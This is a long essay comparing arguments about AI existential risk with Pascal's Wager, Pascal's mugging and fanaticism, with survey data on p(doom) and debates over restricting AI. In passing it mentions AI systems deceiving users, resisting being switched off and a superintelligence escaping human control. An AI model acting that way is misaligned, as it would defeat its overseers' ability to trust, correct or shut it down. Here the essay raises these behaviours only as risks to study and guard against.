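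A 90 per cent chance of heaven is surely better than a 10 per cent chance, but to get that result we need a kind of infinity that shrinks when we multiply it by a probability. Infinities of that kind usually also grow when we add to them, whereas Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing. A defender can give up that part of Pascal's view, and probably should. But the wager then loses its great attraction, which was that the size of the probability didn't matter.

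The last objection is that people can't believe things at will. Pascal anticipates it by having an imaginary opponent complain of being "so made that I cannot believe". He advises him to start by acting like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. Hájek and Jackson distinguish a wager made by believing from one made by acting as if God exists, and anyone can try the second, so the objection isn't fatal. But Pascal admits that his method will "deaden your acuteness", which is worrying if the aim is to reach the truth.

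### The same table for AI

An argument for restricting AI can take a similar form. Restriction here could mean anything from compulsory safety tests to a worldwide ban.

| | Unrestricted AI would be catastrophic | Unrestricted AI would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | Catastrophe less likely, benefits delayed | Benefits delayed for nothing |
| Do not restrict AI | Catastrophe | Full benefits, sooner |

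If we count the catastrophe as an infinite loss, the argument has the same form as Pascal's and the same problems. Restricting AI seldom reduces the risk to zero, so restricting it and not restricting it would both have an expected value of minus infinity, and comparing them would give no reason for caution.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, replied in 2024 that the argument doesn't need an infinite loss. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He says that a 5 per cent chance is not a case of Pascal's Wager, and that many finite losses would still be unacceptable. He concedes that such figures are subjective and shouldn't drive policy alone.

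In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much spending a finite version of the wager would justify. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

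In this calculation, the justified spending depends on the probability. If the risk were one in ten thousand, the same method would justify only $1,000 per person, while Pascal's reasoning would recommend the same bet as before. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They point out that one prominent argument from the value of the far future goes too far, because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

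The AI argument is also a case for action, while Pascal ultimately wants faith. Someone can vote for a fire code without believing that their house will burn down, and the sprinklers will work whatever they believe. Pascal does advise unbelievers to act like believers, but he wants them to come to believe and to live that way until death. A government, by contrast, can restrict AI a little, see what happens and change the policy.

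Evidence also matters more in the AI case than in Pascal's. When Pascal's opponent asks whether there is any way to see the faces of the cards, Pascal answers "Scripture and the rest", but the wager is meant to work without them. Researchers can test whether AI systems deceive their users or resist being switched off, and the results should raise or lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Existing systems may be a poor guide to a superintelligence, so the tests won't settle the matter, but they give people who disagree about the probability some evidence to argue from.

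### What restriction would cost

A society that gives up superintelligence has more to lose than Pascal thought his gambler did. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread fear of superintelligence, now emphasises this loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player could stay healthy by not playing.

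His simplest model compares how long people would live on average if superintelligence were built at once and if it were never built. People alive now have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Building it would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

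The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the threshold would drop to a third. The model counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. It also leaves out the option of waiting. When Bostrom adds that option and assumes that safety research makes progress, the best delay is often a few years, though it can be zero when the risk is low. He favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

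Forgone growth is also a cost, but its size depends on how much the economy would grow without advanced AI. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends a model by Jones and finds that allowing for other sources of growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Presumably the same applies to medicine, since some cures would still arrive later without advanced AI, though too late for people who are dying now.

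### Leben's two catastrophes

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben uses Pascal to argue for building AI. He begins with a lawsuit that tried to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, arguing that it might create a black hole and destroy the earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely but wouldn't call it impossible. To avoid banning everything that carries some remote risk, Leben adds a threshold to Pascal's reasoning, so that only plausible catastrophes count. He then states the case against AI. A plausible risk of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI might plausibly destroy humanity, so the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

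Leben finds all of this credible, but thinks it leaves something out. Humanity might also go extinct because it *didn't* build superintelligence and so couldn't survive some other threat. If both catastrophes are plausible, he argues, their infinite losses cancel out. Only finite considerations remain, such as an end to poverty and disease, and these favour building AI. (Hájek and Jackson mention only the first half of his essay, which makes him sound like an opponent of AI.)

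The decision table should include the second catastrophe, but the two catastrophes don't cancel out. If each choice carries some chance of an infinite loss, each has an expected value of minus infinity. Adding a finite benefit, such as the end of poverty, still leaves minus infinity, so finite benefits can't break the tie, just as they couldn't outweigh the original risk. This is Hájek's problem with infinite losses in place of infinite gains.

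It would be more sensible to ask which catastrophe is more likely. If AI had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and doing without it had a 1 per cent chance, few people would consider the two risks equal. Timing also matters. Leben illustrates his argument with an Isaac Asimov story in which humanity needs AI to overcome the heat death of the universe, but that threat leaves plenty of time for safety research, while an engineered pandemic might not. The probabilities could favour building AI soon, but Leben would have to argue for them.

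### Doctorow's question

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow compared Bengio's argument to Pascal's Wager in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on his site Pluralistic in April 2026. The two had appeared together at a public lecture in Montreal, where Bengio said several times that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. He objects to the AI version of the wager by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?"

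He illustrates it with money. By his count, people have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a machine god, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants another two or three trillion. Elon Musk talks about enclosing the sun to power AI. If all that fails, a believer can still say that enclosing another sun would work.

These examples describe people building superintelligence. Bengio wants those people to be more careful, so their spending isn't part of his wager. The question is a good one to ask the builders, because they can always say they need a little more computing power. But they can still lose if investors stop paying, which Doctorow expects to happen. The money has also achieved more than he allows, since AI systems have become far more capable as spending has grown.

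A different version of the question does apply to people who call for restrictions. If a government restricts AI and no catastrophe follows, we can't tell from that alone whether the restrictions worked or there was never any danger. Pascal's gambler is in a similar position, because if there is no God, he dies without finding out that he lost. A precaution might last for ever if nobody can find out that it is unnecessary.

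Those who want restrictions can answer by saying in advance what would end them. Bengio's main complaint is that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. A reliable way to do this would remove much of his reason for restricting it, although he would still worry about people misusing it. This is harder for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, even though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They should explain when the ban should end.

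Doctorow ends by offering Bengio what he calls a side-bet. Bengio runs LawZero, an initiative to produce AI that is safe, open to inspection and publicly beneficial. Doctorow wants public digital infrastructure too, as a defence against corporations, which he describes as artificial life forms that have already escaped human control. He proposes that they build it together now, and promises to help fight the "evil god" afterwards if it still looms. This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement about probabilities, because the infrastructure would be useful whichever of them is right about superintelligence. But Bengio thinks that superhuman AI might arrive soon and that laws and treaties can take decades, so for him, waiting until the infrastructure is built may leave too little time to deal with the danger.

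### Many gods and many dangers

A 2026 review in The New Republic of *The God Test*, by the journalist Robert Wright, opens with Diderot's objection that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. The reviewer calls Pascal's Wager a meme, counts Roko's basilisk among its descendants, and asks whether AI is a god, a devil, a successor species, an industrial technology or just a clever trick. According to the reviewer, Wright wants us to bet on the first three. His book presents AI as a threshold in the history of life, and Publishers Weekly quotes him as saying that our decisions could lead to "irreversible dystopia" or to a much better world. The response proposed in Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* about the book, includes new forms of international governance.

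The reviewer likes international governance but thinks Wright is wrong about evolution, which has no direction or endpoint for AI to reach. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument for AI risk, which doesn't depend on a theory of where evolution is going. The reviewer adds that eighty years under the threat of nuclear war haven't made nations wiser or more cooperative, and that both "doomers" and "evangelists" lack intellectual humility. But being unsure whether AI is a god or a tool isn't a reason to treat it as a tool. Bengio also appeals to humility and draws the opposite conclusion, that we should take precautions because we don't know what AI will become.

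The imam causes more trouble when we turn to policy, because more than one catastrophe can go into the table. Here is a version that a supporter of racing ahead might use:

| | A hostile rival would use superintelligence to rule the world | No rival would |
|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | Tyranny less likely | Some safety lost |
| Slow down | Permanent tyranny | Little lost |

If permanent tyranny is counted as an infinite loss, the decision table seems to require racing to build AI, however unlikely the tyranny is. Peter Thiel's fear of a world government powerful enough to stop AI would give a third table, which would favor opposing global regulation. The same reasoning therefore leads to conflicting advice.

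The perverse master who punishes those who bet on him has a counterpart in the AI debate. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the pause could give the lead to the people most likely to cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good."

Pascal's defenders replied that some possibilities are likelier than others, and the same reply works better here because people can investigate the possibilities. They can find out how far behind the careless developers are, whether those developers would join a pause, and how quickly safety research is advancing. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cut the risk from careful developers by four percentage points. It would be worth considering if it raised the risk from careless developers by one point, but it would make things worse if it raised that risk by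 six. Nobody knows the true figures, but we can say what would count as evidence about them, which nobody has been able to do for Cargile's gods.

Bengio takes the fear of rivals seriously, especially the fear that AI could help autocrats entrench their power. He thinks a treaty is possible because a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten every country, so even rivals share an interest in preventing it. Checking compliance is harder because software is easy to hide. Governments might build controls into advanced chips, which are more difficult to hide and made by only a few companies. That plan would fail if someone found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power. Bengio also worries that governments will put the danger of a rival first because war is familiar and therefore easier to imagine than a runaway AI.

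Some precautions make sense under both tables. Bengio argues that countries can afford safety research while they continue developing AI. He also wants AI companies to protect their most advanced systems from theft, which would help against careless and hostile rivals alike.

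## Small probabilities, huge stakes and Pascal's mugging

A finite version of Pascal's Wager avoids the paradoxes of infinity but leads to Pascal's mugging, because a large enough reward can make up for any probability, however small. Critics who call AI risk Pascalian often have this version in mind. They suspect that people who worry about AI have multiplied a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous number of lives.

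### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a way of writing very large numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, in a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. With four, it is far larger still.

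Yudkowsky, who did most to start the field of AI risk, named Pascal's mugging, the fallacy that critics now accuse the field of. He was thinking about how to design an AI. Suppose it gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. A threat involving magic needs a long description, so its probability is tiny. But changing the number of victims from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3 hardly lengthens the description. The probability falls a little while the stakes grow enormously, so an AI that maximised expected value would hand over the money. It might even neglect the whole earth for the sake of such threats. Yudkowsky would rather question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he admitted that he couldn't state the rule that made refusing correct.

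Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money tomorrow. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal doubts that he has that much. So the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) of them. The expected gain is

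(10¹⁸ × 1/10¹⁶) − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

One way to refuse, which Baumann (2009) defends in *Counting on numbers*, is for Pascal to trust the mugger less as the promise grows, as he did when the mugger offered money. His trust would have to fall faster than the promise grows. For example, if Pascal gave a promise of 10¹⁹ days only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, its expected value would be a tenth of a day, and he could keep his wallet. Such a steep fall in trust is harder to justify in Yudkowsky's version, where a much bigger number makes the threat barely more complicated.

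Another possible reply, that the stranger could just as easily kill all those people *because* you paid, works only if the two possibilities cancel out exactly. Otherwise, any difference between them is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, and the problem returns.

The programmer Bram Cohen argues that if everyone gave $20 to anybody claiming to be a stranded alien with riches at home, con artists would soon take everything. He would tell the supposed alien that he is willing to help in principle, but has to save his money for a real alien and would like to see some evidence. This is probably the best practical advice, but it doesn't quite solve the puzzle, because someone who strictly calculated expected value would still pay if the promised sum were large enough to cover the money lost to con artists.

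### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

Philosophers call the mugger's logic fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite amount of value, however large, there is some larger finite amount such that a chance of getting it at that probability is better than having the smaller amount for certain.

In Wilkinson's example, you can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One distributes bed nets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. Your donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. If you maximize expected value, you should fund the research, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Most people find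 this absurd, and Wilkinson says he shares that intuition.

Rejecting fanaticism leads to conclusions that also seem absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years and is only 0.1 per cent less likely to work. The person accepts, and the devil makes the same kind of offer again, 50,000 times in all.

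| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | About 37% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who makes all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three positions. You can be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, and make every trade. You can be timid and at some point refuse to give up a small amount of probability, no matter how much the reward increases. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Few people want to deny this, so the choice is between recklessness and timidity.

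Timidity seems less sensible when we apply it to saving lives. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify it so that when it works it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred a fault reduces the number to 999. This would surely make the machine better. The engineer then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the number saved without the fault by ten and reducing the number saved with it by one. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and when the fault occurs it saves nobody. If every modification was an improvement, the last machine must be better than the original. But a timid person has to deny this in some case of this kind.

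One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives or extra years add less and less. The value of helping someone today then depends on how close the universe already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't become trivial just because wonderful things happened long ago in a remote galaxy. Wilkinson similarly objects that you might need to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding where to give your $2,000.

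Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But we can describe outcomes as finely as we like. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. Ignoring all of them would make the offer worthless. Ignoring small probabilities also fails when risks are repeated. Crossing a road once without looking is very unlikely to kill you, but doing it every day for a lifetime is dangerous. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, disregarding only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But that rule is timid too, so it has the same problem with the life-saving machine.

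Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. He adds that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. This weakens the argument that fanaticism must be false because it feels wrong. But it also weakens our confidence in the calculations, since people who can't feel the difference between those two figures may not be good at choosing which one to put into a formula.

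Nobody has found a comfortable solution to this problem. An argument for reducing AI risk is therefore much stronger if it works whether or not one accepts fanaticism.

### Arguments from astronomical stakes

Some arguments about existential risk don't meet that standard. Bostrom himself produced the best-known example. He imagined a future with trillions of digital minds throughout the cosmos and gave it a 1 per cent chance of being possible. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. That value comes almost entirely from the number of future people, just as the value of his mugger's offer comes from the number of happy days.

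The philosopher Dylan Balfour makes the parallel explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub asks a modern descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible claims about how long humanity might last and on the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect its future, and it requires no magic powers. He is harder to dismiss than Bostrom's mugger, who calls himself an operator from the Seventh Dimension, because the stranger's premises come from published research.

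If the future could contain a septillion beings, a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them all amounts to helping a thousand beings in expectation, which beats most charities. Ozy Brennan's essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which defends concern about AI, calls people who reason this way "very silly". At such odds, any action might matter. Delaying a stranger on his way home, for example, might lead him and his wife to conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person in history. Nobody knows whether the chance of that is higher or lower than one in a sextillion.

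According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count this problem among the strongest objections to their strong version of longtermism, and one of their replies is to cite Wilkinson and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a different reply from Petra Kosonen, who argues that longtermism can survive even if we discount small probabilities. Both replies defend longtermism, but Jones's case for spending on AI risk didn't depend on it.

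### How likely people think it is

People accused of Pascalian reasoning usually reply, as Bengio does, that the probability isn't tiny. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99, but never one in a sextillion. Brennan's own reluctant guess is about 1 per cent, and we reason about chances of that size all the time.

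Public figures disagree about the probability of AI doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20 and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25. Yann LeCun thinks any number is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People also define doom differently, with some meaning literal extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

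Dates are also misreported. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was for "the next decade". The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then gives the deadline as 2030. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is much less alarming than the same risk over four.

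In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. In the largest, from 2023, AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey used four differently worded questions to check that the result didn't depend on the phrasing. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth. AI has changed a lot since 2023, so these answers are now mainly of historical interest.

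Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey in which the median estimate was 10 per cent. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject was more pessimistic still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that the audience members had chosen to attend and were asked a slightly different question, about AI development that continues "unimpeded".

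For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question.

| Who answered | When | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% | Middle half from 1% to 25% |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | 25% | Mean 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Published March 2026 | Between 40% and 60% | Mean 50.5% |
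| 241 AI models | Published November 2026 | 10% | Middle 90 per cent from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The AI models' estimates are far closer together than the human experts' are. This gives little reason to trust their figure, because the models were trained on many of the same texts, presumably including reports of these surveys.

The human answers depend heavily on who is answering. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. The least worried tended to know the least about AI safety. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the podcast pessimists' argument about self-preservation. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, or people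 who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. Brennan notices the same effect in jobs, since people who expect AI to kill everyone go to work on preventing it, while others do something else. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

Still, about 77 per cent of respondents to Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

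Forecasters give smaller disasters higher probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of a major harm event by 2050, for which $100 billion in damage would be enough to qualify. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) at 70 per cent, and the public at 35 per cent. Most such events would fall far short of extinction, so these figures are weak evidence about p(doom).

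Hanania thinks outsiders can learn little from a field that can't agree on anything. But one of his readers replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same response. Even a sceptic's estimate of one in a thousand would be far too high to make this a case of Pascal's mugging. We routinely guard against much smaller risks. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience, and astronomers watch for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of one hitting us this century is around one in a million or less. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a text for a midwinter gathering popular with rationalists, adds that wearing a seatbelt on a short drive makes sense even if the chance of a serious crash is one in a hundred million.

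The same text denies that any major advocate of AI safety has argued that the probability doesn't matter. That goes slightly too far, given Bostrom's billionth of a billionth, but it fairly describes most people now warning about AI. Yudkowsky complained in *The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that people hear about a large payoff and immediately think of Pascal, when the wager's real flaw is its tiny probability.

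### The chance that you make the difference

A high p(doom) doesn't completely answer the charge, though. In a comment under Brennan's essay, a reader who works in AI safety offered a better version of the objection, which is that even if the risk of extinction is substantial, a typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

A thought experiment that effective altruists discussed online in April 2026 shows why this matters. Imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You say this is a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent, which isn't small. You should still keep your wallet, because the decision depends on the chance that paying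 will change the result, which is minute however likely hell is.

So to show that working on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging, people have to argue that they have a reasonable chance of *averting* doom. The philosopher who devised the thought experiment thinks they do, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone reading such arguments is connected through a few acquaintances to a president or the head of an AI company.

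Suppose your chance is 1 in 10 million. If AI would otherwise kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of lives you save is

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800.

This calculation leaves out future generations. A single vote also has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a very large election, and plenty of people think voting is worth an hour of their time. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2019 that preventing a child's death with malaria nets cost $3,710, a figure Wilkinson cites. Saving 800 lives that way would cost about $3 million, which is more than most people could give away in a lifetime. If your chance were 1 in 10 billion, the expected number of lives saved would be 0.8, and you would do more good by donating a few thousand dollars.

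Estimates of one person's chance of making the difference are guesswork. One supporter of AI safety research starts with a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30 per cent chance that people can solve the problem by working on it harder and earlier. If a team of five raised the odds of success by a hundredth of that 30 per cent over their careers, their chance of making the difference would be 0.03 per cent, or about 60 in a million each. A sceptic gives a similar figure, about 50 in a million or less for almost any individual, but concludes that spending a career on the problem *is* Pascalian.

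They disagree about how much to risk for a small chance of success. Someone might reasonably accept poor odds when voting, which takes an hour, but not when choosing a career, which takes forty years. But safety researchers get paid and have to work at something, so they are risking the good they could have done in another job.

A more important difference between the mugger and an election is why the probability is small. A single vote has a tiny chance of mattering because millions of people share the decision, but we know that the votes together will decide it. If ten thousand people each independently reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, they would together reduce it by 1 in 1,000, which is a great deal. The chance that paying the mugger will matter is tiny because he is almost certainly lying, so ten thousand people could hand over their wallets and still achieve nothing.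 AI safety research resembles both cases. Its effects may add up as votes do, but it is also uncertain whether a particular line of research would help at all.

AI safety work might even do harm. The mugger's victim loses only a wallet, but some people in AI safety think respected projects in their field have made catastrophe more likely. They disagree about which ones. If your work has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in 10 million chance of causing it, the expected result is 800 extra deaths.

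These doubts matter much less for government policy. A large country can license data centres, fund research and negotiate treaties. If the risk is 5 per cent and its policies would remove a tenth of it, they would save 40 million lives in expectation. The case for caring about that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. For a government, a high p(doom) therefore answers most of the Pascalian objection, as long as somebody is able to reduce the risk. Defenders of AI safety who quote p(doom) are often thinking of public policy, while their critics may be thinking about careers and donations, so the two sides can be arguing about different decisions.

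### Numbers without a track record

Some sceptics would still object, because they oppose basing laws and spending on probabilities that come from argument alone, whatever their size. In their view, people who quote p(doom) are telling others to bet without evidence, as Pascal did, though with a higher probability.

Shendruk makes this complaint about Hubinger's 10 per cent, which sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Geoffrey Hinton finds 10 per cent reasonable but concedes in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "nobody knows how to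 estimate it".

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made the most careful version of this argument in an essay on what he calls "Pascal's scams", which an investment blog reprinted in part as *Probability* (2013). In most of life, unlike in a lottery, we don't know the odds. A low probability then reflects poor evidence, and there is usually no practical way to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion. A little more evidence could change such an estimate enormously, and Szabo thinks it is more likely to lower the estimate than raise it, because people tend to imagine dramatic possibilities.

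The difference between those two figures is a serious problem for anyone calculating expected value. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 1,000 risk means 8 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 1 billion risk means eight. The first would justify a large government programme, but the second would justify very little effort.

Szabo was criticizing people who expected the Singularity. In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a 2012 discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, readers were already debating which probability matters. One protested that Yudkowsky's institute had explicitly rejected Pascalian arguments and considered the risk quite probable. Another answered that the institute's work also had to be likely to avert it.

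Szabo was right that the evidence in 2012 was poor. He expected that new evidence would usually shrink such estimates, but AI systems have since become far more capable, which makes at least one step, the arrival of superintelligence, look more likely than it did. How much we can learn about the later steps from the behaviour of existing systems is a separate question.

His argument also counts against confident optimists, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can justify saying that it is one in a billion. Cohen calls predictions of inevitable doom "rank speculation" and says that we could just as plausibly speculate that AI will bring utopia. That is a good reply to someone who is certain of doom, but a poor one to someone who thinks doom has a 10 per cent chance, because that person already gives other outcomes a 90 per cent chance.

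Forecasters can build a track record, at least on nearer-term questions. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then measures how accurate they were. This method can show whose judgment about AI is generally good. It can't directly check a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true.

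The optimizer's curse is also a worry for anyone who compares several options and picks the one that looks best. Suppose ten charities would each save exactly 10 lives with your money, but your estimates are typically off by about 3 lives, and are as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the ten estimates will average between 14 and 15, so you will choose that charity and be disappointed when it saves only 10. If the typical error were 30 lives, the highest estimate would average about 56. Speculative projects therefore tend to rank near the top simply because our estimates of them are so bad.

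The remedy is to start from what such projects usually achieve and move towards the new estimate only as far as its accuracy deserves. If projects usually save 10 lives, give or take 10, and errors follow a bell curve, the corrected figure is

10 + (estimate − 10) × 10² / (10² + error²).

A careful trial that finds 30 lives, give or take 5, comes out at 26. A speculative calculation that finds 1,000 lives, give or take 1,000, comes out at 10.1. Making the claim bigger doesn't help, since a million lives, give or take a million, comes out at barely more than 10. This deals with the mugger, because the uncertainty of his promises grows with their size. Brennan goes further, saying that on fairly reasonable assumptions you would do better never to choose a speculative project, however good it looks.

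The result depends on those assumptions. A bell curve centred on 10 lives practically rules out any project that saves thousands, but such projects exist, including the campaign that eradicated smallpox. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, the formula discounts them too heavily.

The curse is a good reason to distrust claims about how much a particular AI safety project will achieve, especially if someone chose the project because it topped a list. It doesn't show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because the correction applies to estimates of how much good an action would do, and a low corrected estimate may only mean that we don't know how to help. Estimates of p(doom) can suffer from a similar bias if the people with the highest estimates are the most likely to enter the field, which is a reason to give less weight to the 59 summit attendees than to AI researchers in general.

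The curse also applies to the people building superintelligence. They chose their project over many others because its estimated benefits, such as the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, are so large, and those estimates are as speculative as anything in AI safety.

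## Predestination and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

The arguments about wagers assume that people can choose what to do about AI. Some people who build it think they have hardly any choice, because if one company stops, another will carry on. Critics compare this belief to predestination, usually as taught by the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin.

### Calvin's doctrine

Calvin taught that before creating the world, God destined some people for eternal life and all others for eternal damnation, a doctrine theologians call double predestination. In Book 3 of the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, he sharply criticizes people who accept that God chose some for salvation but deny that he destined the others for damnation. Calvin argues that in choosing some people, God passes over the rest "for no other cause but because he is pleased to exclude them".

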